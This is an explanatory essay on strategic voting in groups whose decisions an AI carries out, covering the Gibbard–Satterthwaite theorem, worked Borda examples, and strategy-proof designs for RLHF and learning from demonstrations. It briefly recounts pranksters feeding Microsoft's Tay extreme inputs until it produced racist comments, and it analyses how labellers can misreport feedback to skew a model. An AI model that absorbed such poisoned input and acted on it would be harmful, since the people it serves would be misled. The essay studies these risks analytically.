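# Strategic voting in groups whose decision an AI carries out

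## How a group vote directs an AI, and why honest voting cannot be guaranteed

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that does not match one's real preferences in order to get a better result. Economists and philosophers have studied it mainly in elections and committees, where people carry out the decision, but it also arises when a group votes on what an AI system will do. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under almost every voting rule for choosing among three or more options, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences. Their theorem applies regardless of who or what carries out the decision.

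### Members, ballots and the executing AI

A *member* is a person or organisation with a vote on what the AI will do. Members choose among several options, such as four ways to spend a shared fund, and each submits a ballot, usually a ranking from best to worst. The list of all members' rankings is the *profile*. A *voting rule* turns the ballots into one winning option, and the *executing AI* carries out that option for the whole group. Under *automatic execution*, it does so without any further human decision. A member may also have their own *AI assistant*, which helps them decide how to vote or votes for them.

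The choice of voting rule alone can decide the outcome. The lecture slides *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2025) give an example in which nine voters choose lunch. Four rank salad first, then pizza, then burger. Three rank burger, pizza, salad, and two rank pizza, burger, salad. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, picks salad. *Instant-runoff voting* repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choice until one option has a majority. Pizza is removed, its two ballots pass to burger, and burger wins by five to four. With m options, the *Borda rule* gives each ballot's first choice m−1 points, the second choice m−2, and so on down to zero. Pizza then wins with 11 points against 8 for each rival. Pizza is also the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority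 vote.

A *sincere ballot* states the member's true preferences, and a *misreport* is any other ballot. A ballot is *pivotal* if changing it would change the outcome. A misreport is a *profitable manipulation* if it gives the member an outcome they truly prefer to the one their sincere ballot would give. "Manipulation" implies no moral judgment here, and the survey chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* also uses it as a technical term for strategic misreporting. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

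### Votes that already direct algorithms

The best-documented case is 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to other nonprofits. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with it for a year (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). Its dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. The researchers recruited 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, and 15 of them finished all the individual sessions. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, where the two differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and similar factors. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule,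 and those who did chose whichever of the two models represented them better.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule merges the rankings into one list. The individual models are AI assistants in the sense above, since each votes on behalf of one member. A dispatcher receives the merged list as a recommendation, along with each recipient's Borda score and average rank within each stakeholder group, and makes the final decision, so the result of the vote is not carried out automatically.

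At the charity, people still choose who receives each donation. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and its partners use. In 2023 the platform handled 43.5 million pounds of food, and human dispatchers routed every delivery. A newer feature suggests a ranked list of recipients based on opening hours, accepted food types, distance and donation history, but a person still picks from it. Ridge defends this arrangement in *People Over Algorithms*, arguing that local knowledge beats any algorithm.

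Botto, an AI image-maker launched in 2021 by a team of artists and technologists, comes much closer. It is governed by a DAO, or "decentralised autonomous organisation", whose members run shared funds and rules by online vote. By Botto's own account, the system generates tens of thousands of prompts and images a week and cuts them down to 350 without human editing. These join a pool of 1,050. Members see two images side by side and put voting points on the one they prefer. They receive these points for holding Botto's token or certain of its digital collectibles. Each week one winning image becomes a digital collectible and goes to auction. Botto held 52 such auctions in 2025 and reports about $1.84 million in total art revenue for that year. The votes also train the image model, so they affect what the AI makes next as well as what it sells now. However, the group delegates only a modest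 decision, since a poor choice costs it roughly one week's sale.

Botto also shows why the term "true preferences" needs care. Its creator, Mario Klingemann, told Fortune (2025) that members may feel torn between voting for the image they like and the one they think will sell. Members receive part of the auction proceeds, in proportion to their stake. A member who ranks a dull but saleable image first because they want the money is voting sincerely, since a sincere ballot reports which outcome the member wants, for whatever reason. The same member would be misreporting if they wanted the saleable image to win but put their points elsewhere to stop a rival that might beat it.

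Many projects that advertise AI in group decisions use it to vote or to inform voters, rather than to carry out the result. *DAO-AI* (2025) presents a system that reads a proposal, the forum discussion and the voting so far, then produces its own decision but does not execute anything. The paper evaluates the system on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. Such tools have done poorly as businesses so far. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* lists several closures, including x23.ai, which had supplied AI summaries and tracking to 29 DAOs before it shut down in September 2025. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) shows continued interest in the WeBuildAI design. It proposes that people who contribute components to a shared AI could govern it by having each component rank the alternatives and combining the rankings by the Borda rule, but the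 researchers ran their own systems centrally and did not build the voting part. In none of these cases does a group vote trigger a high-stakes action with no person in between.

### One misreport among five members

Five members vote on options A, B, C and D, and an AI will carry out the winning option. They use the Borda rule, which gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last. Members 1 and 2 rank the options A, B, C, D. Members 3 and 4 rank them B, A, C, D. Member 5 ranks them C, A, B, D.

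| Option | Members 1 and 2 | Members 3 and 4 | Member 5 | Sincere total | Total after member 3's misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 3 | 2 + 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 2 + 2 | 3 + 3 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If everyone votes sincerely, A wins by one point. Member 3 prefers B and already gives it the full 3 points, so cannot add to B's score but can take points away from A. If member 3 reports the ranking B, C, D, A, A drops from second place to last on that ballot and loses two points, and B wins by 11 to 10. The reported ranking places D above A, although all five members, including member 3, think D is the worst option.

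Member 3's single false ballot made B win instead of A. This is a worse result for the majority, since members 1, 2 and 5 all prefer A to B. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by three to two, C by four to one and D by five to nothing.

To make B win outright, Member 3 had to submit one of only two of the 24 possible rankings of the four options, those that put B first and A last. The milder misreport B, C, A, D produces a tie at 11. Member 3 also had to know, or guess well, how the other four would vote. The search for a useful misreport grows with the number of options and members, and for some rules it is *NP-hard*, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and that no known fast method solves all cases.

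Switching from the Borda rule to instant-runoff voting solves the problem for this particular profile. D and then C drop out, member 5's ballot passes to A, and A wins by three to two whatever ranking member 3 submits. But under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, instant-runoff voting must be open to strategic voting on some other profile, and so must any other rule that meets the theorem's conditions.

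### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that no reasonable voting system could rule out strategic voting. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. In the vocabulary above, the theorem is as follows.

Suppose a voting rule (1) always picks exactly one winner, (2) uses no chance, (3) has at least three options that can win, (4) accepts every possible ranking from every member, and (5) has no dictator. Then, for at least one combination of members' true rankings, at least one member can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking while the others vote honestly.

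Each condition does some work:

- One winner. The rule must name a single option, with a fixed way to break ties. An executing AI that needs one command forces this on the group anyway.
- No chance. The same ballots must always produce the same winner. A rule that draws one ballot from a hat is outside the theorem.
- At least three attainable options. An option is attainable if some profile makes it win. What counts is how many options can win, whatever the number printed on the ballot. With only two, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof, because a vote for the less-liked option can only help that option.
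- All rankings allowed. Any member might hold any ordering of the options. If everybody knew in advance that certain orderings never occur, a rule could exploit that.
- No dictator. A dictator is a member whose favourite among the attainable options wins at every profile, whatever the others submit. Dictatorship is perfectly strategy-proof. The dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else's ballot matters.

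Some voting rules avoid this result by dropping one of these conditions, but doing so has drawbacks. When the first four conditions hold and members never rank two options equal, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial.

The conclusion, which people sometimes overstate, is only that in at least one profile of preferences, at least one member can gain by voting dishonestly. It does not establish how often such profiles come up, whether the member would notice, or how much harm would follow. Most of the disagreement about strategic voting is over these questions.

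### Why the theorem is true

Mehlhorn and colleagues present a short proof by the economist Philip Reny that uses a 1977 result of Muller and Satterthwaite as an intermediate step. The proof assumes that a rule meets the first four conditions and is strategy-proof and, for simplicity, that every option is attainable. It then shows that some member must be a dictator.

The first of two preliminary facts is that a strategy-proof rule must be *monotone*: if X wins, and members then change their ballots without moving any option from below X to above it, X still wins. Suppose one member makes such a change and the winner switches from X to W. If the old ballot was the member's true ranking, it must have placed X above W, or the member could have profited by submitting the new one. X is therefore still above W on the new ballot. But then a member whose true ranking was the new ballot could profit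 by submitting the old one, which would make X win. A strategy-proof rule allows neither manipulation, so the winner must still be X.

The rule must also be *unanimous*, meaning that X wins if every member ranks it first. X is attainable, so it wins for some set of ballots. Moving X to the top of each of those ballots, and then reordering the options below it, never moves another option above X, so X still wins.

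The proof now starts from a profile in which every member ranks X first and Y last, so X wins. One member after another then raises Y, one position at a time, to the top of their ballot. At the end all of them rank Y first and Y wins, so the winner changed at some point. By monotonicity, it can only have changed from X to Y, and only when Y passed X on somebody's ballot. That person is the pivotal member. The table follows the rankings from there. "Earlier" members are those whose ballots changed before the pivotal member's.

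| Stage | Earlier members | Pivotal member | Later members | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the switch | Y, X, … | X, Y, … | X, …, Y | X |
| Just after the switch | Y, X, … | Y, X, … | X, …, Y | Y |
| Push X down for the others | Y, …, X | X, Y, … | …, X, Y | X |
| Bring in a third option Z | …, Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y, … | …, Z, X, Y | X |
| Swap X and Y for later members | …, Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y, … | …, Z, Y, X | X |

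To show that X wins in the third row, we start from the profile just after the switch, where Y wins. Moving X down on every ballot except the pivotal member's moves no option above Y, so Y still wins. If the pivotal member then puts X back above Y, only those two options trade places, so the winner is X or Y. If it were Y, returning X to its old position on the other ballots would again move no option above Y, and Y would win in the profile just before the switch. But X won there, so X must win in the third row.

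In the fourth row, the members rearrange other options without moving any of them from below X to above it, so X still wins. In the fifth row, only X and Y trade places, so the winner is again X or Y. Ruling out Y requires a third option, Z, which every member now ranks above Y. If Y won, they could all move Z to the top without raising any option past Y, so Y would still win even though everybody ranked Z first, which contradicts unanimity.

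So X wins in the last row, although every member except the pivotal one ranks it last. In any other profile where the pivotal member ranks X first, every other member ranks X at least as high as in that row, so X wins there too by monotonicity. The pivotal member can therefore impose X. The same argument applies to every option, and the pivotal member must be the same each time, because two members who could impose different options could make both win at once, which is impossible. That member is a dictator, so every strategy-proof rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator.

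### Ratings, clicks and observed behaviour

Instead of ranking options, members of a group could rate them from 0 to 10, approve as many as they like, or let the AI infer their preferences from their conduct. Gibbard covered these methods in the same paper, where he derived the voting result from a wider theorem about *game forms*. A game form is any procedure in which each participant takes some action and the combination of actions determines the outcome. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, defines a game form as *straightforward* if every participant, whatever their preferences, has an action that serves them at least as well as any other no matter what everyone else does. Gibbard proved that a game form with at least three possible outcomes is straightforward only if it has a dictator.

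Approval voting illustrates this. Each member approves any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose ties go to the option later in the alphabet, and a member prefers A to B to C. If the others have given A and B four approvals each and C none, the member should approve only A, because approving B as well creates a tie that B wins. If the others have given A two approvals and B and C four each, the member should approve both A and B, because approving only A lets C win the tie. No ballot is best in both situations. Both of these ballots are still consistent with the member's true ranking, because neither approves an option while leaving out one the member prefers. For ratings and approvals, then, the wider theorem shows that the best ballot depends on how the others vote, not that members must misrepresent their preferences.

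Community Notes, the system that attaches user-written context to posts on X, uses ratings to select notes. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a statistical model that splits each rating into the rater's general generosity, the fit between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and a remainder that belongs to the note itself. The system selects a note when that remainder passes a threshold. This favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, and it makes crude bloc voting less effective. But the system is still a game form. Across several notes there are more than two possible outcomes and no rater is a dictator, so if raters may hold any preferences over which notes appear, some of them will sometimes get a result they prefer by rating strategically.

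Inferring preferences from behaviour does not rule out strategic voting. *Aggregation* warns that behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want, because habit, fatigue and strategy also shape it. A WeBuildAI participant who understood the Borda step could have answered the pairwise questions to train a model that always ranked a rival recipient last. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it copes well with noisy estimates of people's true preferences. That robustness does not protect against deliberate misreports, which push the result in one direction, whereas random errors tend to average out across voters.

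### Why a perfectly obedient AI does not help

Much work on AI safety concerns whether a system does what its principals tell it to. The AI in the five-member example does. The ballots are valid, the count is right, the command is "carry out B", and the AI carries out B. The problem arises earlier, in how the members' preferences become a command. For each winning option, an obedient AI produces the same outcome as a human official would, so it doesn't change the incentives that the voting rule gives each member.

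A cleverer AI might seem able to do more, by reading the ballots, spotting member 3's trick and working out what the group really wants. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, supply a model that shows the difficulty. They treat the AI system itself as a function f that receives an input X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and returns an output Y:

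f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

Once X is fixed, f is a voting rule, however much intelligence it contains. In one example from Bachmann and colleagues, a chatbot advises school-leavers on degree courses, and the stakeholders include eight educational institutions that each want the answers to feature their own agenda. If the system learned to discount exaggerated statements, an institution would choose its statement with the discount in mind. The detection step is part of f, so Gibbard's theorem applies to the whole. Bachmann and colleagues also point out that most AI systems are probabilistic, which puts them outside the 1973 theorem as stated. But randomness by itself helps little, because Gibbard showed in 1978 that only a narrow family of lotteries is strategy-proof. An AI would avoid this problem only if it learned the members' preferences from something they could not influence.

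Misreporting also differs from three other ways in which a group can end up with an outcome it did not want.

| Problem | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | A member's ballot differs from that member's true preferences | Nothing in the ballots, the count or the AI's actions |
| Vote buying | Somebody pays a member to cast a particular ballot | The payment or the promise |
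| Hacking the count | Somebody alters the ballots or the tally | A recount from the original ballots |
| Disobedience | The executing AI does something other than the winning option | A comparison of the winning option with what the AI did |

The boundaries are not always sharp. Botto's voting rule lets anyone gain voting points by buying its token, so buying influence there does not break the group's rules. Secure software can prevent a hacked count, and monitoring can catch a disobedient AI. Neither helps against member 3's strategic vote, because the ballot B, C, D, A is identical to the one a member who sincerely held that ranking would cast.

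## The view that the group needs rules under which honesty always pays

Nothing in a ballot shows whether it is sincere, so some researchers argue that a group should remove the reason to misreport instead of trying to spot misreports. On this view, a group that directs an AI should use a strategy-proof rule, even though the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves few such rules and each has a drawback.

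### The case for strategy-proof rules

The AI acts on what members report. If one member exaggerates, a highly capable AI will find the best option for preferences the group does not hold, and the most skilful liar will gain most. Making the AI better at optimising only fits its choice more closely to those false preferences. Proponents therefore treat honest reporting as part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that strategic feedback can make a system less fair as well as less effective.

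Strategy-proof rules also protect members who know little about the others. Member 3's trick under the Borda rule depended on predicting the other four ballots, which gives well-informed members an advantage. Under a strategy-proof rule, members can vote just as effectively without predicting how others will vote. The ballots also remain a usable record of what members want, which matters for a system like WeBuildAI because it applies each participant's answers to every later donation.

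Developers who train AI systems on human judgments face the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists incentives for truthful feedback among the economic questions that such training raises. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that the annotators who rate an AI's outputs become strategic once they understand how the system combines their ratings. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues think misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, but expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

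### An AI that learns from several people's demonstrations

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the assistance game, a model in which a robot acts for one person but is at first uncertain what that person wants. The two share a goal, so the person benefits from teaching the robot honestly. When the robot serves several people who want different things, it tries to maximise a combination of their payoffs. Each person cares about their own payoff, so teaching becomes strategic.

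In the version closest to a vote, each person demonstrates how they would perform a task. The robot infers what each of them values, combines the results and acts. Demonstrating is a move in a game form, so Gibbard's theorem applies. If people care much less about the demonstration itself than about what the robot does afterwards, a deterministic method can give everyone a demonstration that is always best only if it has a dictator or leaves the robot just two possible courses of action.

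Fickinger and colleagues tested a common learning method with two simulated people on a five-by-six grid. Each square had three features, and each person had a weight for every feature. The robot inferred a single set of weights from two 40-step paths, one demonstrated by each person, and then followed the best path under those weights. The second person's weights were 0.9, 1 and 0. This person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person valued only the first feature. When the first person valued only the third feature, the second person's best demonstration, found with an optimisation program, was misleading.

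The robot aims to match the average of the demonstrations, so a person can mislead it by exaggerating to offset what the others demonstrate. Suppose one of two people wants the robot to spend 10 steps in an area, and the other demonstrates none there. If the first person honestly demonstrates 10 steps, the average is 5, but if they demonstrate 20, the average is the 10 they want. With N people, the ideal misleading demonstration is N times what one wants minus the sum of what the others demonstrate. The experiment used simulated people, so it shows that the incentive exists but not that real people would act on it.

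A second paper from the same year, subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), discusses a real case of insincere teaching. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme inputs. Tay is weak evidence about voting because it did not combine preferences by any announced rule, but it does show that people will give a learning system input that they would not produce in ordinary life.

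### When misleading the AI costs something

Lying becomes less attractive if people experience the results of their own demonstrations. In Fickinger and colleagues' bandit setting, people take turns controlling the robot and receive the payoff of each action they choose. After each person has had T rounds, the robot picks one action for everybody by plurality vote, counting each person's most frequent choice as their vote. Anyone who wants to mislead the robot must therefore choose an action they like less in some of their rounds.

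Honesty is always best in this setting once the number of rounds, T, exceeds 2C/ε, where C is an upper limit on how much anyone values their favourite action and ε is a lower limit on the gap between a person's favourite and next-best actions. If C is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, more than 12 rounds are enough. The resulting rule is neither a dictatorship nor limited to two options, so it avoids the theorem's restriction.

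Even one consequential round makes misreporting beneficial in fewer cases. The December paper considers plurality voting with three people and three options, where ties are broken at random and each person's values for the options add up to 1. Suppose one of the other two people votes for your second choice and the other votes for your third. A sincere vote creates a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to you on average, while a vote for your second choice makes it win. Misreporting therefore benefits you if your second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible sets of values. If you also receive the value of the option you vote for, misreporting benefits you only if twice the value of your second choice exceeds the value of your first choice plus 1/3, which is true of only one ninth of the sets.

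However, voters normally give up nothing to cast a ballot. This escape suits groups whose members do the work themselves before an AI takes over, as dispatchers at a food charity do, but a one-off decision has no such period. The loss from lying may also have to be very large. In the December paper's grid simulation, the strategic demonstrator had a reason to be honest when the direct payoff from the demonstration counted more than 100 times as much as the payoff from the robot's later behaviour.

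Honest demonstrations also reveal each person's favourite action but not which action would be a good compromise. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each demonstrates their own favourite, which has a total value of 0.6, so the robot never learns that the middle action has a total value of 0.8.

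### What one dishonest labeller can do

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labellers compare pairs of AI responses, and training pushes the AI towards responses like those they choose. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate how much each labeller cares about each feature of a response, then look for the behaviour with the highest total value.

In their simplest example, labeller 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeller 2 only about feature 2. Response a contains half a unit of each feature. Response b contains three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, a wins with a total value of 1 against 3/4, and labeller 1 gets 1/2. But labeller 1 can pretend to dislike feature 2 exactly as much as labeller 2 likes it. The two weights for feature 2 then cancel, and b wins by 3/4 to 1/2. Labeller 1 gets 3/4 and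 labeller 2 gets nothing.

In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost worthless to everyone. Suppose all the other labellers value response a highly, while response b gives the remaining labeller a little value and otherwise consists of a feature nobody cares about. If that labeller claims to care enormously about the useless feature, b wins. This works only if the labeller's claimed intensity matches that of all the others combined. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall length would prevent this, but it would not fix the two-labeller example, where labeller 1 could report weights of about 0.71 and −0.71 and b would still win.

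With k labellers, any strategy-proof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for deterministic methods by treating each response as an option, which turns the method into a voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must then have a dictator or choose between only two options. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, while the others' favourite is almost as good for the dictator. The rule still picks the dictator's favourite, which benefits one person, over an alternative that benefits nearly all k. With ten labellers, the group gets about a tenth of the value it could have had. Randomised methods do no better in the worst case.

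These results weaken the case for insisting on strategy-proofness everywhere, since a bad rule can leave honest members as badly off as if they had been deceived under a good one. Proponents reply that many real decisions do not meet all of the theorem's conditions, and that a group can take advantage of these exceptions.

### Offering only two options

A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, but somebody has to choose the options. In the five-member group, a chair who prefers B could put B against C. B would win four to one, and A, the Condorcet winner, would not be on the ballot.

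Members can still gain by voting insincerely when the group splits a choice among three options into a series of two-option votes. Suppose three members rank the options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. The group first chooses between X and Y, then puts the winner against Z. If everyone votes sincerely, X wins the first round and Z, the first member's last choice, wins the second. If the first member instead votes for Y in the first round, Y beats X and then beats Z. Gibbard's theorem applies because the whole procedure has three possible outcomes, even though each round has only two options.

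### Single-peaked preferences and the median rule

Some options lie along a line, such as the maximum amount that an AI may spend without asking. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each member has a favourite point and, of any two options on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. The group can then ask each member for their favourite and choose the median, the middle value when the answers are in order.

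Suppose five members want spending limits of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000. The median is $30,000. If the member who wants $60,000 claimed to want a million, the median would still be $30,000. Claiming to want less than $30,000 could only lower the median, moving it further from $60,000. The same argument works for any odd number of members. If your favourite is above the median, reporting anything else above the median changes nothing, and reporting something below it can only move the result further from your favourite. The same holds in reverse if your favourite is below the median, and if it is the median, you already have what you want.

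An average would not have this property. The average of the five answers is $42,000, but the member who wants $60,000 could get exactly that by claiming to want $150,000, the same overcorrection that worked on the robot.

The members' preferences in the original vote between A, B, C and D are also single-peaked if the options are arranged in the order B, A, C, D. Two members have their peak at B, two at A and one at C, so the median is A. Member 3's trick no longer works, because members name only their favourite under the median rule and member 3 cannot rank A lower.

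The rule requires everyone's preferences to fit a single line that the group knows in advance. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*, consider this requirement often impractical. For example, a member who thinks a security upgrade is worth doing properly or not at all will rank a half-measure last, so that member's preferences have two peaks. Fickinger and colleagues rule out this solution for learning from demonstrations because people's preferences about real tasks often have several peaks.

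### The median remedy for RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to RLHF. Their method uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate the weight that labeller gives each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the AI can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If this holds and there is no estimation error, the AI pushes a feature as high as possible when its median weight is positive and as low as possible when it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so each feature becomes a separate two-option majority vote and exaggeration achieves nothing. The assumption fails in the two-labeller example, because the AI can get more of feature 1 only by giving up feature 2.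 It also fails for a fixed budget, where money spent on one purpose can't be spent on another.

Even when the assumption holds, honesty is only approximately best, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median and create small incentives to misreport. The limit on what a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that labeller provides, so halving it takes four times as many.

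The remedy also loses the group some value, because a median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If three labellers mildly want more of a feature, with a weight of +1, and two strongly want less of it, with a weight of −10, the median is +1 although the weights add up to −17. This loss shrinks as the number of labellers grows, if they resemble random draws from a population without too many extreme views. Estimation error causes a further loss, and the upper bound on that loss grows in proportion to the number of labellers. A large group therefore needs many comparisons from each person.

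### Random dictatorship

A group can also use *random dictatorship*, in which each member names a favourite and a randomly drawn member's favourite wins. Your ballot matters only if you are drawn, and then you get what you named, so you have no reason to name anything but your true favourite. In the five-member group, A and B each have a 40% chance of winning and C has a 20% chance.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over *unilateral* schemes, in which only one member can affect the outcome, and *duple* schemes, which restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options. Random dictatorship is the only such rule that is also efficient, meaning that it never produces a result when another would be better for some members and worse for none.

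That last result assumes that no member ranks two options equal. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that if members can be indifferent between options, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness. Indifference is likely when an AI offers a long list of similar plans.

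Random dictatorship is also bad at finding compromises. Suppose five members have five different favourites but all rank the same sixth option second. The sixth option never wins, even if every member would prefer it to the lottery. And the group can't reduce the role of chance while keeping the guarantee of honesty. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barbera (1977) proved that any rule that respects unanimous agreement and leaves less to chance, in a sense he defined, is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

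### Whether a group would honour the lottery

Suppose the draw picks member 5, so C wins. The other four members all prefer A to C, and they have the votes to overturn the result. If members expect this, the rule they actually face is a lottery followed by a possible majority vote, and random dictatorship's guarantee of honesty does not cover that rule.

Members also have good reasons to object before the draw. If each member of a group of 100 has an equal chance of being drawn, one member who wants the AI to sell the entire endowment has a 1% chance of getting their way in each vote. Over 100 such votes, the chance that this happens at least once is about 63%.

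Automatic execution helps with the first problem. A committee can see the result of a draw and refuse to act on it, but an executing AI can carry out C as soon as the draw selects it, which makes the group's promise to accept the result more credible. However, the majority can still vote to reverse the action if it is reversible. If it is irreversible, the group can't go back on its promise, but an unlucky draw does permanent damage, which gives members a stronger reason not to adopt the rule. Members also need to be able to check that nobody, including the AI's operator, chose or predicted the random number.

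Chance-based rules therefore suit an AI best when it makes many small decisions. If the food charity drew one of its 15 participants at random for each donation and followed that person's model, each participant would decide about 100 of every 1,500 donations. The luck would largely even out, and the rule would work much like dividing influence proportionally. Automation does much less to make a lottery acceptable for a single, high-stakes decision.

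### Building the lottery into a model

The August 2026 paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues shows that an AI can get the same overall effect without drawing a name each time. In their setting, the AI answers many queries, each with two possible responses, and a member's benefit from a response is a weighted sum of its features. They summarise the AI's behaviour by its *impact*. For each query, they subtract one half from the probability that the AI chooses the first response, then multiply the result by the first response's features minus the second's. The impact is the average of these products over all queries. Multiplying a member's weights by the impact gives that member's average gain over random answers, so two models with the same impact are equally good for every member.

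Random dictatorship produces, on average, the average of the impacts that members would each choose if they could pick the model alone. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can achieve this average exactly, or as closely as desired if the average lies on the boundary of what is possible. The developer therefore needs only one model instead of one per member. The match applies to each member's average benefit, so on a particular query the model's probability of giving a response may differ from the share of members who favour it.

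No member sees a named person's choice imposed on everyone, which may make the rule easier to accept. But the model's individual answers are still random, so a one-off decision made this way is a lottery.

Random dictatorship can greatly reduce the group's total benefit when a few members care strongly about something that most others mildly oppose. Suppose nine members each gain 1 from response X and one member gains 100 from response Y. Random dictatorship chooses X 90% of the time, for an expected total gain of 18.1. Always choosing Y would give 100, and tossing a coin would give an expected 54.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do in cases of this type.

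They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, WeBuildAI's food donations, trolley problems, and 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot responses. On the chatbot data, though, some people were worse off than they would have been with random answers. The same was true under ordinary RLHF and under a model that maximised total benefit. These results are reassuring about typical disagreements, but less so about members competing for a shared fund, where a few may have far more at stake than the rest.

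Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools all comparisons without recording who made them, approaches a strategy-proof rule as labellers make fewer random errors. The apparent conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues arises because they study a different method, in which the system estimates how strongly each person cares and so rewards exaggeration. Pooling treats each answer as one vote between two responses, so labellers cannot exaggerate how strongly they care. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result also requires the training queries to resemble those the AI later faces, and it assumes that the benefit to each member is a weighted sum of known features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites earlier work in which standard training amounts to using the Borda rule when the system lacks information about some of what shapes people's preferences, which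 gives labellers reasons to misreport.

### Payments

Payments can also make honesty the best strategy. In the VCG mechanism, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, members state how much each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. A member whose report changes the winner pays the amount that the others lose as a result.

| Value in dollars | X | Y | Z |
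|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 60 | 50 |

X wins. Without member 1, Y would have won and given the other two $60, so member 1 pays $60 and comes out $10 ahead. If member 2 instead claims that Y is worth $55, Y wins with $75. Without member 2, the others would have had X, worth $70 to them, instead of Y, worth $20. Member 2 therefore pays the $50 difference for a result worth only $40 to them. In general, a lie that changes the result never leaves the liar better off, because the payment is at least as large as what they gain.

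The mechanism protects against individuals acting alone, but not against members who cooperate. If members 2 and 3 each claim that Y is worth $1,000, Y wins by so much that neither claim alone changes the result, so neither member pays anything. The rule also requires members to put a price on every option. Fickinger and colleagues point out that willingness to pay is hard to link to how much people benefit, especially when some are richer than others. A wealthy member could outbid poorer members who have more at stake. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for RLHF, although other researchers have designed payment rules for it.

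### Whether a capable AI could infer true preferences

Gibbard's theorem still applies when a capable AI tries to work out what members really want, because its inference becomes part of the voting rule, as the previous section explained. This is a reply to critics of strict strategy-proofness who might argue that such an AI makes all these restrictions unnecessary.

Making the AI more intelligent does not solve this problem. If the AI infers everyone's ranking and then applies the Borda rule, member 3 only needs to give the same reasons, and the same answers to follow-up questions, as someone who really ranks the options B, C, D, A. The AI then has no basis for treating the two differently.

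A clever AI may still deter some lies in practice. Member 3 might not know how a person with that ranking would behave, and a poor imitation could backfire. But honesty then depends on members not understanding the system, a much weaker guarantee than a strategy-proof rule.

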